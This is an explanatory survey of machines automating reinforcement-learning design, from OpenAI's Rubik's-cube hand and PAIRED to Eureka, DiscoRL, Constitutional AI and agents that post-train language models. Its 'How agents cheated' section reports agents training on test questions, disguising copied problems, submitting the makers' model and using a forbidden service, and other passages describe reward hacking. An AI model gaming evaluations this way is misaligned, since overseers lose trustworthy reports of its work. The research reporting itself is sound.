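In nearly all the cases described so far, people chose what the learner practised on, wrote its reward and designed its learning rule. They left only small parts of this work to programs, such as choosing how steep ANYmal's simulated hills should be. From 2019, researchers began to hand the three jobs over to programs, usually one at a time.

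### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI entirely in simulation. No simulator matches a real hand and cube exactly, so engineers often use domain randomization, varying the simulated friction, sizes and weights between practice attempts. A policy that copes with all the variations is more likely to work in the real world. Engineers usually choose the range of each setting by hand, test the policy on the robot and adjust the ranges.

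At OpenAI, a program chose the ranges:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with settings based on measurements of the real hand.
2. The program picks one setting, such as the size of the cube, and fixes it at one edge of its current range. It draws the other settings at random from their own ranges.
3. The policy tries to manipulate the cube under these conditions, and the program counts how many moves succeed.
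4. After enough attempts, the program compares the average with two thresholds. If the average is above the upper one, the program moves that edge outwards by a fixed step. If it is below the lower one, the program moves the edge inwards.

Between these tests, the policy practises on conditions drawn from the full ranges. The curriculum therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end, the simulated cube ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres wide, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

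In the real-world test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it through a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, each flip bringing another face to the top. This is about as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled cube. Each policy had ten trials.

| Who set the ranges | Training | Average moves completed, out of 50 | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
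| People | Two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Program | Two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Program | Several months, with more computing power | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Program (same policy, with the cube's state read by camera only) | Several months, with more computing power | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside a modified cube reported how far each face had turned. Only the first two rows compare the methods fairly, and on the cube they differ little. A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, gives clearer evidence. After the same training time, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 targets in a row on the real hand, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. In simulation the two did about equally well, with 42.5 and 40.5. The automatic ranges therefore helped mainly with the transfer to the real hand.

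The policy has a memory, which lets it adapt while it handles the cube. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory during a trial, the policy slowed and then recovered. It also partly adapted when they disabled one of the hand's joints.

People still wrote the reward, which gave points for progress towards the next move, added 5 for completing it and subtracted 20 for dropping the cube. A standard solving program chose the moves. During the months of training, the team also changed the simulator and the network's design, and used distillation to transfer the skill to each new network.

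### Alice and Bob

The cube program adjusted the conditions of a task that people had chosen. In asymmetric self-play, one policy generates goals for another. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, gave two policies, Alice and Bob, the same simulated robot arm and objects on a table.

Alice moves the objects around for a fixed time, and the arrangement it leaves behind becomes Bob's goal. Bob then starts from the original arrangement and tries to reproduce Alice's. Alice produced the goal with the same arm, so there is at least one way to reach it.

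Alice earns 5 if Bob fails, plus 1 for any valid goal, meaning that Alice moved something and knocked nothing off the table. For stacking one block on another, Alice earns 6 if Bob cannot copy this and 1 if Bob can. Bob earns 1 for each object in the right place and 5 more when all of them are, so Bob can earn 7 for a goal with two blocks. As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder goals to keep earning the 5.

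When Bob fails, it also trains on a record of Alice's moves as an example of how to reach the goal, so the teacher supplies example actions as well as tasks. Without these examples, Bob failed completely on every test task.

Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on human-designed goals that they had kept out of training. With one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack them. A policy trained directly on these four tasks learned nothing, and one trained with a hand-designed curriculum never learned to pick up or stack blocks. The team says it spent considerable time improving these alternatives, though another team might have designed a better curriculum. Alice also found goals that nobody had planned, such as a tower that stays up only because the arm holds it in balance.

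In a larger version with up to ten objects of many shapes, Bob could set a table and solve simple puzzles it had not practised. It had trouble with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks. All of this happened in simulation, which the method depends on because Bob must start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice.

Plappert and colleagues describe the goals as discovered "without any human priors". This goes a little too far, because people chose the arm, the table and the objects, and decided what counted as a valid goal. Alice lost 3 points for leaving an object outside an area that people had marked out.

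### Regret

Alice can only rearrange objects in a world that people have built. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained a network to build the world itself. In their main experiments, the network places a starting point, a goal and walls on a grid, and a student has to find its way to the goal.

The designer's reward is hard to choose. A designer rewarded when the student does badly soon learns to wall off the goal, which teaches the student nothing. Placing the walls at random avoids this, but random walls almost never form a real maze.

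The method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, called PAIRED, adds a second learner that attempts the same mazes as the student. The designer's reward is the regret:

regret = reference learner's score − student's score

Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with faster runs scoring higher, and that the two learners score as follows on four mazes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

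| Maze | Reference learner | Student | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal next to the start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Long, winding maze | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both learners fail, or for a trivial one, because both succeed. The best choice is the easiest maze the student cannot yet solve, since the reference learner finishes it quickly and scores highly. Once the student learns to walk around a wall, the regret in the third row drops to zero and the winding maze becomes the best choice. The mazes therefore get harder without anyone setting a schedule.

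The reference learner is also rewarded with the regret, and the student receives its negative, so the student increases its reward by narrowing the gap between their scores. In practice, each learner attempts a maze several times, and the program calculates the regret by subtracting the student's average score from the reference learner's best. If the reference learner scores 0, 0.6 and 0.8 and the student scores 0, 0 and 0.6, the regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

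Dennis and colleagues tested the students on hand-drawn mazes they had never practised on. Students trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder one called Maze in 18%. For students whose designer only tried to make them fail, the figures were 10% and 0%. Students trained on random walls solved neither.

Regret compares the student with a reference learner, which may itself be weak. If neither learner can solve a difficult but possible maze, its regret is zero and the designer gains nothing by choosing it. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training ends at a point where the student cannot do better by changing, and the designer and the reference learner cannot do better even by changing together, the student's policy minimizes its worst-case regret. If the designer and the reference learner could still gain by changing together, though not separately,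 the proof guarantees only that the student does at least as well as the reference learner on every maze. Training several learners against each other may also never settle.

### A language model that writes reward code

A robot rewarded only for finishing a hard task may never finish it, and so have nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore also reward partial progress, and they design these rewards mostly by trial and error. When Park and colleagues removed these rewards in their tests, a simulated robot hand learned nothing.

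Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this work to GPT-4, the OpenAI language model released that year. Eureka works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can sense and do, and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. It writes 16 different reward functions as computer code.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
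4. A program scores each policy with a measure of success that people wrote, such as whether an object has reached its target.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, together with a text summary of how the success score and each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, producing up to 400 reward functions per task. When GPT-4 saw only the success score instead of the text summary, results on one set of tasks fell by 28.6% on average, probably because a single score does not show which part of a reward is at fault.

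An example from the paper shows what the revisions look like. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand, and the final reward has this form:

reward = 0.5 × closeness to the target angle + 0.3 × closeness of the fingertips to the object − 0.2 × penalty for spinning too fast

An earlier draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping away. A later revision corrected this, but the new speed penalty is also flawed. It applies above a speed of 0.5 and is calculated as exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed increases. The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.007 at 1.5, so a hand that is already spinning too fast could reduce its penalty by spinning faster. Ma and colleagues do not report that this happened. The loop evaluates a reward by the trained policy's success score, so it would catch such a mistake only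 if the mistake lowered that score.

### How good were the machine-written rewards?

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including walking machines, a drone and pairs of hands. Ma and colleagues say that Eureka beat expert human rewards on 83% of the tasks. This figure appears to include ties, since in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of the 29 in total. The average improvement over the human rewards was 52%, on a scale where 100% is the human reward's advantage over training on the success measure alone.

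Engineers had tuned the training settings to suit the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage in the comparison. Eureka also had an advantage, because it could check hundreds of candidate rewards against the same measure used in the final comparison. GPT-4 probably had not memorised the human solutions, because its training data ended in September 2021, around or before the time the tasks became public.

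Many of Eureka's rewards had little in common with the human ones, especially on hard tasks, and some tended to go down when the human reward went up. Eureka also produced a reward that trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which human-written rewards had not done. The policy first had to practise turning the pen to random positions, a curriculum that people had chosen.

A good success score does not always mean that people like the result. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, replacing the automatic summary with a person's comments on how it moved. They then showed 20 people videos of this robot and of one trained with the best fully automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, which ran more safely and steadily but a little slower.

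### When the reward worked only in simulation

The next test, on a real four-legged robot, failed at first. In simulation, a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends to pick rewards that don't penalise this. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well in the simulator by behaving in ways no real robot can use. When Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran such a policy on the real robot in *DrEureka*, it did not move forward at all.

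They added an instruction telling GPT-4 to consider safety, such as smooth and stable movement, and let it choose the ranges for domain randomization. A program tested an early policy in simulations with different friction, weight and other settings, and recorded the values at which the policy still worked. GPT-4 then chose which settings to vary, and by how much, within those limits. It picked a narrow range for gravity, and its written explanation was that small changes could stand in for gentle slopes.

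The target was to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Reward and physical settings | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka reward, settings not varied | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka reward, settings not varied | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka reward, ranges chosen without the tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
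| DrEureka, best of 16 versions | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The second and third rows show that most of the original problem was in the reward, because the safety instruction alone got the robot walking almost as fast as the human design did. But GPT-4 could not choose sensible physical settings without test results. In the fourth row, 15 of the 16 policies moved the robot so jerkily and dangerously that they often triggered the motors' emergency cut-off.

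The average is the fairer comparison with the human design, because the team could identify the best version only by trying all 16 on the robot. It is also the fairer comparison for a robot hand that had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The best DrEureka version turned the cube almost three times as far as the human design. On average, the DrEureka versions turned it 44% further than the human design but dropped it more often.

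The team then tried a task with no human design to copy: making the robot balance and walk on a yoga ball. In the laboratory, with a person holding a strap in case the robot fell, it stayed on for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

The DrEureka paper describes the process as free of human intervention, which is true of the search in simulation, but people wrote the safety instruction and tested the policies on the real robot. Machine-written rewards also did not solve the problem of reward design. In a *Nature* commentary, Lehman (2025) lists designing robust rewards for complex real-world tasks among the field's unsolved challenges, and gives the example of a language model that learns to flatter its users because flattery earns good feedback.

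### Searching for a learning rule

The policies in all these systems still learned through algorithms designed by people. In Q-learning, for example, people wrote the formula for the target that each estimate should move towards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues had asked whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas. The rule their system learned on simple tasks, such as moving around a grid, also worked on Atari games.

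In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this on a much larger scale. They searched for a neural network that would do the job of the Q-learning formula. They call the result DiscoRL. The search works like this:

1. Many learners start out, each with its own network and its own game. Each learner's network outputs the probabilities of its actions and a list of other numbers, whose meaning nobody has defined.
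2. A separate network, the rule, takes in a learner's recent actions, rewards and outputs. It produces targets for the outputs.
3. Training changes each learner's weights so that its outputs come closer to the targets.
4. A program measures how much reward the learners now earn. It also calculates how a small change in the rule's weights would have increased that reward, by tracing the effect back through the learners' updates.
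5. The program changes the rule accordingly, and the cycle repeats, with fresh learners replacing old ones from time to time.

The rule starts with random weights and teaches learners nothing useful. The search improves it using only the reward earned by the learners it trains. Engineers then freeze the rule and use it to train new learners. In the earlier sections' terms, the rule is a teacher that supplies a target for every update, but no one specifies what makes a target good.

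Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games. They tested the resulting rule, Disco57, on two collections of games that the search had not used, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these collections to the search, which produced Disco103, named after its 103 games. They also tested both rules on three other games: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

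The rules beat or came close to the best existing methods on a number of these benchmarks, and the search found better rules when it had more games and more experience. According to Lehman, this success on unfamiliar games sets the work apart from earlier research, while the main conceptual advance was a new way to represent the learning rules. The undefined outputs had also come to predict events such as large rewards, and how undecided the learner's future choices of action would be.

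### Outside tests of the discovered rule

Google DeepMind released Disco103, so others could test it. Gaspard (2026) used it in *GREMLIN* to train small networks on six tasks and compared the results with DQN, the deep Q-learning method behind the Atari results of 2013 to 2015.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
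| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Higher scores are better, and DQN won four of the six. This is consistent with the *Nature* results, which used large networks, camera-like images and far more practice. Gaspard's learners read the console's memory and trained for 4 million steps. But the test suggests that the discovered rule is not better than older ones in every setting, and that a user with a small problem may do better with DQN.

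The Disco103 rule carries a memory from one update to the next. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested the effect of this memory by erasing it after each update. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, learners with the memory did well even when all rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. Without it, they did well only when the rewards were normal or larger.

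Luo also reversed the controls in Catch halfway through training, so that left became right. Learners using Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, mostly because DQN was learning from a larger store of steps recorded before the change. When Luo gave both methods stores of the same size, DQN came out slightly ahead, and its lead grew when Luo also emptied the stores at the moment of the change.

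A user has few ways to adjust the discovered rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* tested it in two simulated tasks where several learners adapt to one another.

In this 2026 paper, tuning two standard settings changed Disco103's scores by only 0.001 and 0.016, while the same tuning raised the scores of MAPPO, a human-designed method for groups of learners, by 0.06 and 0.12. The difference in how the two methods behave therefore seems to come from the rule itself, which nobody can edit line by line like a formula.

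Lehman points out that people defined the space of rules the search could explore, which excludes truly different ideas about learning. The search also proceeded by many small improvements, and Lehman doubts that this leads to endless invention. Language models can instead write learning algorithms as code. According to the summary *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind did this with its coding system AlphaEvolve, which found new algorithms that beat leading existing ones in games with hidden information. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted that researchers had hardly compared the ways of discovering rules.

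### Random games as teaching material

DiscoRL learned from games that people had designed. To find out whether a machine could supply the games too, Gaspard generated them from neural networks with random weights. In each game, the learner receives 32 numbers and a clock, and has four possible actions. One random network determines how the numbers change after each action. Half of the reward depends on matching the action that a second random network selects, and the other half is a score that a third network gives to the resulting situation.

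Many such games would be pointless, so Gaspard kept only those in which a version of DQN did better than repeating one action or a fixed sequence of actions. The search used 16 of them. The resulting rule trained better learners than the random rule it started from on all 26 test games, including the six human-designed tasks in the table above. Its learners scored below DQN on all six, and their scores varied. In Space Invaders, three of the five learners scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

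This small experiment by one researcher ran the search only once, so it shows only that random games can teach a rule something useful. People also still helped shape the tasks, since Gaspard designed the recipe for the games and selected them with a human-designed algorithm.

### What people still fixed

| System | What a machine decided | Measure of success set by people | World built by people |
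|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, 2019 | Ranges of the simulated conditions | Moves completed | Model of the hand and cube, and the list of settings to vary |
| Alice and Bob | Goals | Objects close enough to their target positions | Robot arm, table and objects |
| PAIRED | Positions of the start, goal and walls | Reaching the goal | Grid and the kinds of object on it |
| Eureka | Reward code | Success score for each task | Simulators for 29 tasks |
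| DrEureka | Reward code and ranges of physical settings | Walking speed, cube rotation or time on the ball | Simulators and a safety instruction |
| DiscoRL | Learning rule | Reward in each game | 103 existing games |
| Gaspard's rule | Learning rule and the details of each game | A fixed recipe for random rewards | A fixed recipe for random games |

In every row, people decided what success meant, though Gaspard left the details to chance. Eureka wrote the reward that the policy trains on, but it still chose among rewards using a score written by people. If that score is wrong, a better search will exploit the mistake more thoroughly, as happened with the motionless robot.

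People also set the computing budget, which strongly affected what the machines found. OpenAI used 64 graphics processors and 920 other computers for its Rubik's cube policy, which gathered about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. The versions that trained for two weeks on a quarter of this hardware never got through half a scramble. The search for Disco103 ran for 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips. Gaspard's search used eight shared graphics processors and about 225 million steps of practice, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. Nobody has yet run a search on random games with a budget like Google's, so it is unknown whether one could produce a rule as good as DQN.

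## Language models that train language models, 2022 to 2026

Eureka used a language model to write rewards for robots, and language model developers use similar help to train their own models. A language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that has finished only this stage, called a base model, continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asked. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers, and then use reinforcement learning.

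The hard part of training a language model by reinforcement learning is defining the reward. Unlike a game of Go, which has rules for deciding who won, two answers to a worried patient can't be ranked by a fixed rule. At first, developers paid people to compare answers. Since 2022, other language models have made many of these comparisons, written many of the example answers used in training and, most recently, run whole training projects.

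### Judging answers by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wrote 16 short principles and called the list a constitution. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Training then went like this:

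1. A model answers requests designed to provoke harmful answers. A program then prompts it to criticise its own answer in the light of one principle, drawn at random, and to rewrite the answer. After several rounds, the model trains on the rewritten answers.
2. The improved model writes two answers to each request.
3. A judging model receives the request, both answers and one principle in the form of a multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" show how strongly it prefers each answer.
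4. Training fits a reward model to these comparisons. This is a network that gives any answer a single score.
5. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores.

The comparisons in step 3 are the AI feedback. Step 4 turns them into scores with a standard formula:

probability that A is better = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the judging model gives answer A a probability of 0.8. If the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5, the formula gives 0.62, so training pushes the scores further apart. At a difference of 1.39 the formula gives 0.80, which matches the judgement. The reward model is fitted to many comparisons at once, so it learns general features of the answers the judging model tends to pick and can score answers outside those comparisons.

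People did more of this work than the term "AI feedback" suggests. The reward model learned from about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by the judging model and about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Still, crowdworkers rated the assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on people's judgements of harm. It also tended to explain its objections, while the older assistants had given evasive answers.

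The method is also open to reward hacking. Assistants trained for too long added stock phrases of reassurance to many of their answers because the reward model scored such phrases highly. Bai and colleagues responded by rewriting some of the principles. They were able to do this because people can read and change the list, although nobody can inspect in the same way how the judging model applies a principle to a particular answer.

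In *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers tested AI feedback on text summarisation. In 71% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. With human feedback the figure was 73%, so the AI's comparisons were nearly as useful as people's. The judging model had learned from text that people wrote, which is probably why its preferences were so close to theirs.

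Anthropic still works this way, but in January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. It uses Claude to write training conversations based on the document and to rank possible answers. Like the two rules of the Reading robots, such a document defines what counts as good before learning starts. Unlike "get further away", which needs no interpretation, a word like "wise" leaves a great deal to the judging model.

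### Learning from worked solutions

A teacher model can also write the answers that a student copies. A well-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It learned this mainly by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result. DeepSeek then used R1 to help collect about 800,000 worked examples, and fine-tuned smaller models that other companies had published on these examples with supervised learning.

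This is distillation in a loose sense. The Atari students received their teacher's probabilities, while these students only learn to predict each next token of the teacher's text. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and on the easier MATH-500. All the students in the table started from versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

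| Model | Weights (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 32 | 47.0% | 91.6% |

R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the largest student is not quite as small by comparison as the table suggests. The two models with 32 billion weights give the most informative comparison. One was trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of checkable rewards as R1, and it solved far fewer of the hard problems than the other, which was trained to imitate R1's solutions. R1 had apparently learned ways of reasoning that the smaller model did not learn by itself. Distillation was therefore a much cheaper way to get a good small model, provided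 that somebody else had already paid to train the teacher.

Training the student models required only text from R1. Anyone who can collect a model's answers can train another model on them, and the text may carry traits that no reader would notice.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A student model that learns only from finished solutions gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied the remedy that *Actor-Mimic* had used for Atari games. The student learns "on-policy", meaning from text that it has written itself.

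The student writes an answer, and a program runs the teacher over the same text to find the probability that the teacher would have given each token. In the version that later developers mostly adopted, every token receives a penalty:

penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". For the tokens up to the equals sign, both models give probabilities of about 0.95, so the penalties are close to zero. At "54" the student's probability is 0.60 and the teacher's is 0.01, so the penalty is 4.09. Training makes "54" less likely in this position and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole answer a reward of zero, and the student would need many attempts to learn which token was wrong. The average penalty equals the distillation loss used for Atari networks, with the student and teacher swapped.

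The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both were applied to a model of 8 billion weights that had already learned from a teacher's texts and solved 42.8% of the problems on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning raised this to 55.5% in 17,920 graphics-processor hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 65.5% in 1,800. These hours don't include training the teacher. One of the Qwen3 family's larger teacher models solved about 73%.

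On-policy distillation requires the developer to run the teacher and read out its probabilities, and the two models must divide text into the same tokens. It therefore suits companies that train students from their own models, and by 2026 several used it to combine skills. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash learned from several teachers, each trained by reinforcement learning to do one kind of task well. GLM-5, a Chinese model from early 2026, went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and each round tended to damage skills from the previous ones. In a final round of distillation, earlier versions of GLM-5 served as teachers and restored the lost skills.

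### Ten hours to train a model

In all these methods, people still planned the training, collected the data and started the programs. An AI agent can now do these things too. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write files, run commands and search the web, and then work from the results.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents can improve a language model from start to finish. For each task, an agent received a base model, the name of a test the model should do better on, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It had to find its own data and write its own training program. Each agent had 28 tasks, pairing four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights with seven tests. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, science questions, programming, creative writing, health advice and function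 calling, which means writing a correct command for another program.

In one attempt, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma at programming. The untrained model failed every problem in a first check. The agent downloaded about 203,000 training examples and wrote a filter to remove those that resembled the test. It then started a training run that was far too long for the time available, and the run stopped after almost six hours, 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run and found that the result would not load because a file was missing. After the agent fixed this, the model solved 28.7% of the problems. A last run with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent.

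Rank and colleagues combined the seven tests into one score. Each test's weight is 1 divided by the gap in scores between the base models and the versions their makers had post-trained, so tests on which post-training normally gains little count for more.

| Model tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Makers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| Trained by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% |
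| Trained by GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Base models, given a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Base models, no examples | 7.5% |

The fifth row matters most for judging the agents. Base models fail many questions because they answer in the wrong form, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. Opus 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher than the base models with examples, and that lead came entirely from function calling, where it raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%. By the published weights, function calling contributed 5.7 points to Opus 4.6's score of 23.2 and only 0.1 to the base models' 18.1. On the other six tests taken together, the base models with examples scored slightly higher.

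Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, since this mostly requires teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. Getting near 50% probably takes distillation from a stronger model, reinforcement learning or something new. The agents rarely tried these methods. Every agent relied on supervised fine-tuning, and most spent their time adjusting the data and settings. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning and with a simple check of the final answer as the reward. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

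The agents could beat a model's makers on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought the Gemma model to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version, and an agent brought another model, SmolLM3, to 91%, against 84% for its maker's version. An agent also brought Gemma to 33% on science questions, against 31% for Google's version, though such a small difference could be luck. Google had aimed for a model that was good at many things and had used far more computing power, while the agent had to improve only one test score. The makers could no doubt have built better specialists too.

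The software that people wrote around the agent also mattered. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own tool for running it and 7.7% with an open-source alternative. Scores also varied widely between runs, and in function calling the model's standard deviation was larger than its average.

### How agents cheated

Under the few rules, agents could not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model from the one they had received. All the agents showed that they knew they could not train on the test questions. In one run, Claude considered using the makers' finished version of a model but dropped the idea because the instructions required the base model. However, when Rank and colleagues had a language model check the code and data of a later batch of agents, it flagged 23 cases of training on test material.

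In one blatant case, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit, meaning to memorise the questions. Opus 4.6 went to more effort in one run, putting programming problems from the test into its training data and adding a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to spot. In another run, it studied which test questions its model had failed and generated training data to target those weaknesses. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted the makers' own finished model and stated this in its code.

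Some of the violations may not have been deliberate. The function-calling data on a popular website has a section labelled "train" that contains the test, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it repeatedly. Its record 89% came on the same test, so that figure deserves some caution, even though any flagged run received the untrained model's score. Early in another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate data. About four and a half hours later, after many failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think that by then the rule was no longer in the text the agent could take into account.

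Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that stronger agents are better at finding shortcuts. Their data only partly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. The detected cheating lowered Opus 4.6's average, so it does not explain the agent's first place. Cheating that the checking model missed would have raised the average, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can both miss cheating and flag honest runs.

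This is an indirect form of reward hacking. The agent that set up the training rigged the test, while the student model only learned what its training data contained. People who looked only at the final score would have concluded that the student had become a good programmer.

### Higher scores later in 2026

Within months, other groups had raised the scores by giving agents a better setup to work in. These groups often aim for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the successor does the same.

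Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) thought agents lacked the practical habits of experienced engineers, so in *AutoTrainess* they wrote these habits down as procedures the agent must follow. The agent has to inspect the test's format before preparing data, use one fixed training program, try a small run before a large one, look at 15 randomly chosen answers after each evaluation, and log every experiment. GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% on the full benchmark with these rules and 23.2% without them. The cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more, rising from 12.1% to 19.6%.

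The gain for GPT-5.4 is about as large as the differences between laboratories' results. Rank and colleagues had measured the same model at 20.2% without such help, on a faster chip. In a smaller test with one base model, removing the rules for training while keeping the others lowered the score from 32.6% to 20.2%, below the 26.7% of an agent with no rules. The parts therefore seem to work only as a set. Yu and colleagues describe the procedures as human experience made explicit, so AutoTrainess trains models better partly because people taught it how.

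Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, split the work among several agents in September 2026. Their starting point was an earlier finding that a single agent tends to choose a training strategy early and spend the rest of its time on small adjustments. In RSI-Master:

1. A main agent proposes research directions but runs no experiments itself.
2. Worker agents each follow one direction. They prepare data, train models and receive overall scores, but cannot see the protected test questions or answers.
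3. Reviewer agents check the workers' conclusions against the stored records, which include the training data and the history of each model.
4. The main agent uses these reviews to continue, repeat, split or abandon a direction.

The workers all act through a fixed set of tools, which determine what they can change and permanently record every experiment. Du and colleagues tested the system on one base model, Qwen3-4B, and used Kimi K3 as the language model for every agent. RSI-Master scored 54.5%, compared with 46.5% for its best rival and 66.5% for Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model.

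These figures are much higher than the 23.2% of March, but the two scales differ. Du and colleagues took a plain average of the seven tests, and their untrained model already scored 28.1%. On function calling, the untrained model scored 64.0%, which beat Alibaba's 63.0% and left RSI-Master, which scored 64.5%, almost no room to improve. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between the untrained model and the makers' version each agent closed.

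| Agent | Base models | Untrained | Agent's result | Makers' version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, as measured by Rank and colleagues | 4 | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 with *AutoTrainess* | 4 | 7.5% | 26.9% | 51.1% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software | 1 | 28.1% | 43.7% | 66.5% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 in its own team of agents | 1 | 28.1% | 46.5% | 66.5% | 48% |
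| Kimi K3 with *RSI-Master* | 1 | 28.1% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 69% |

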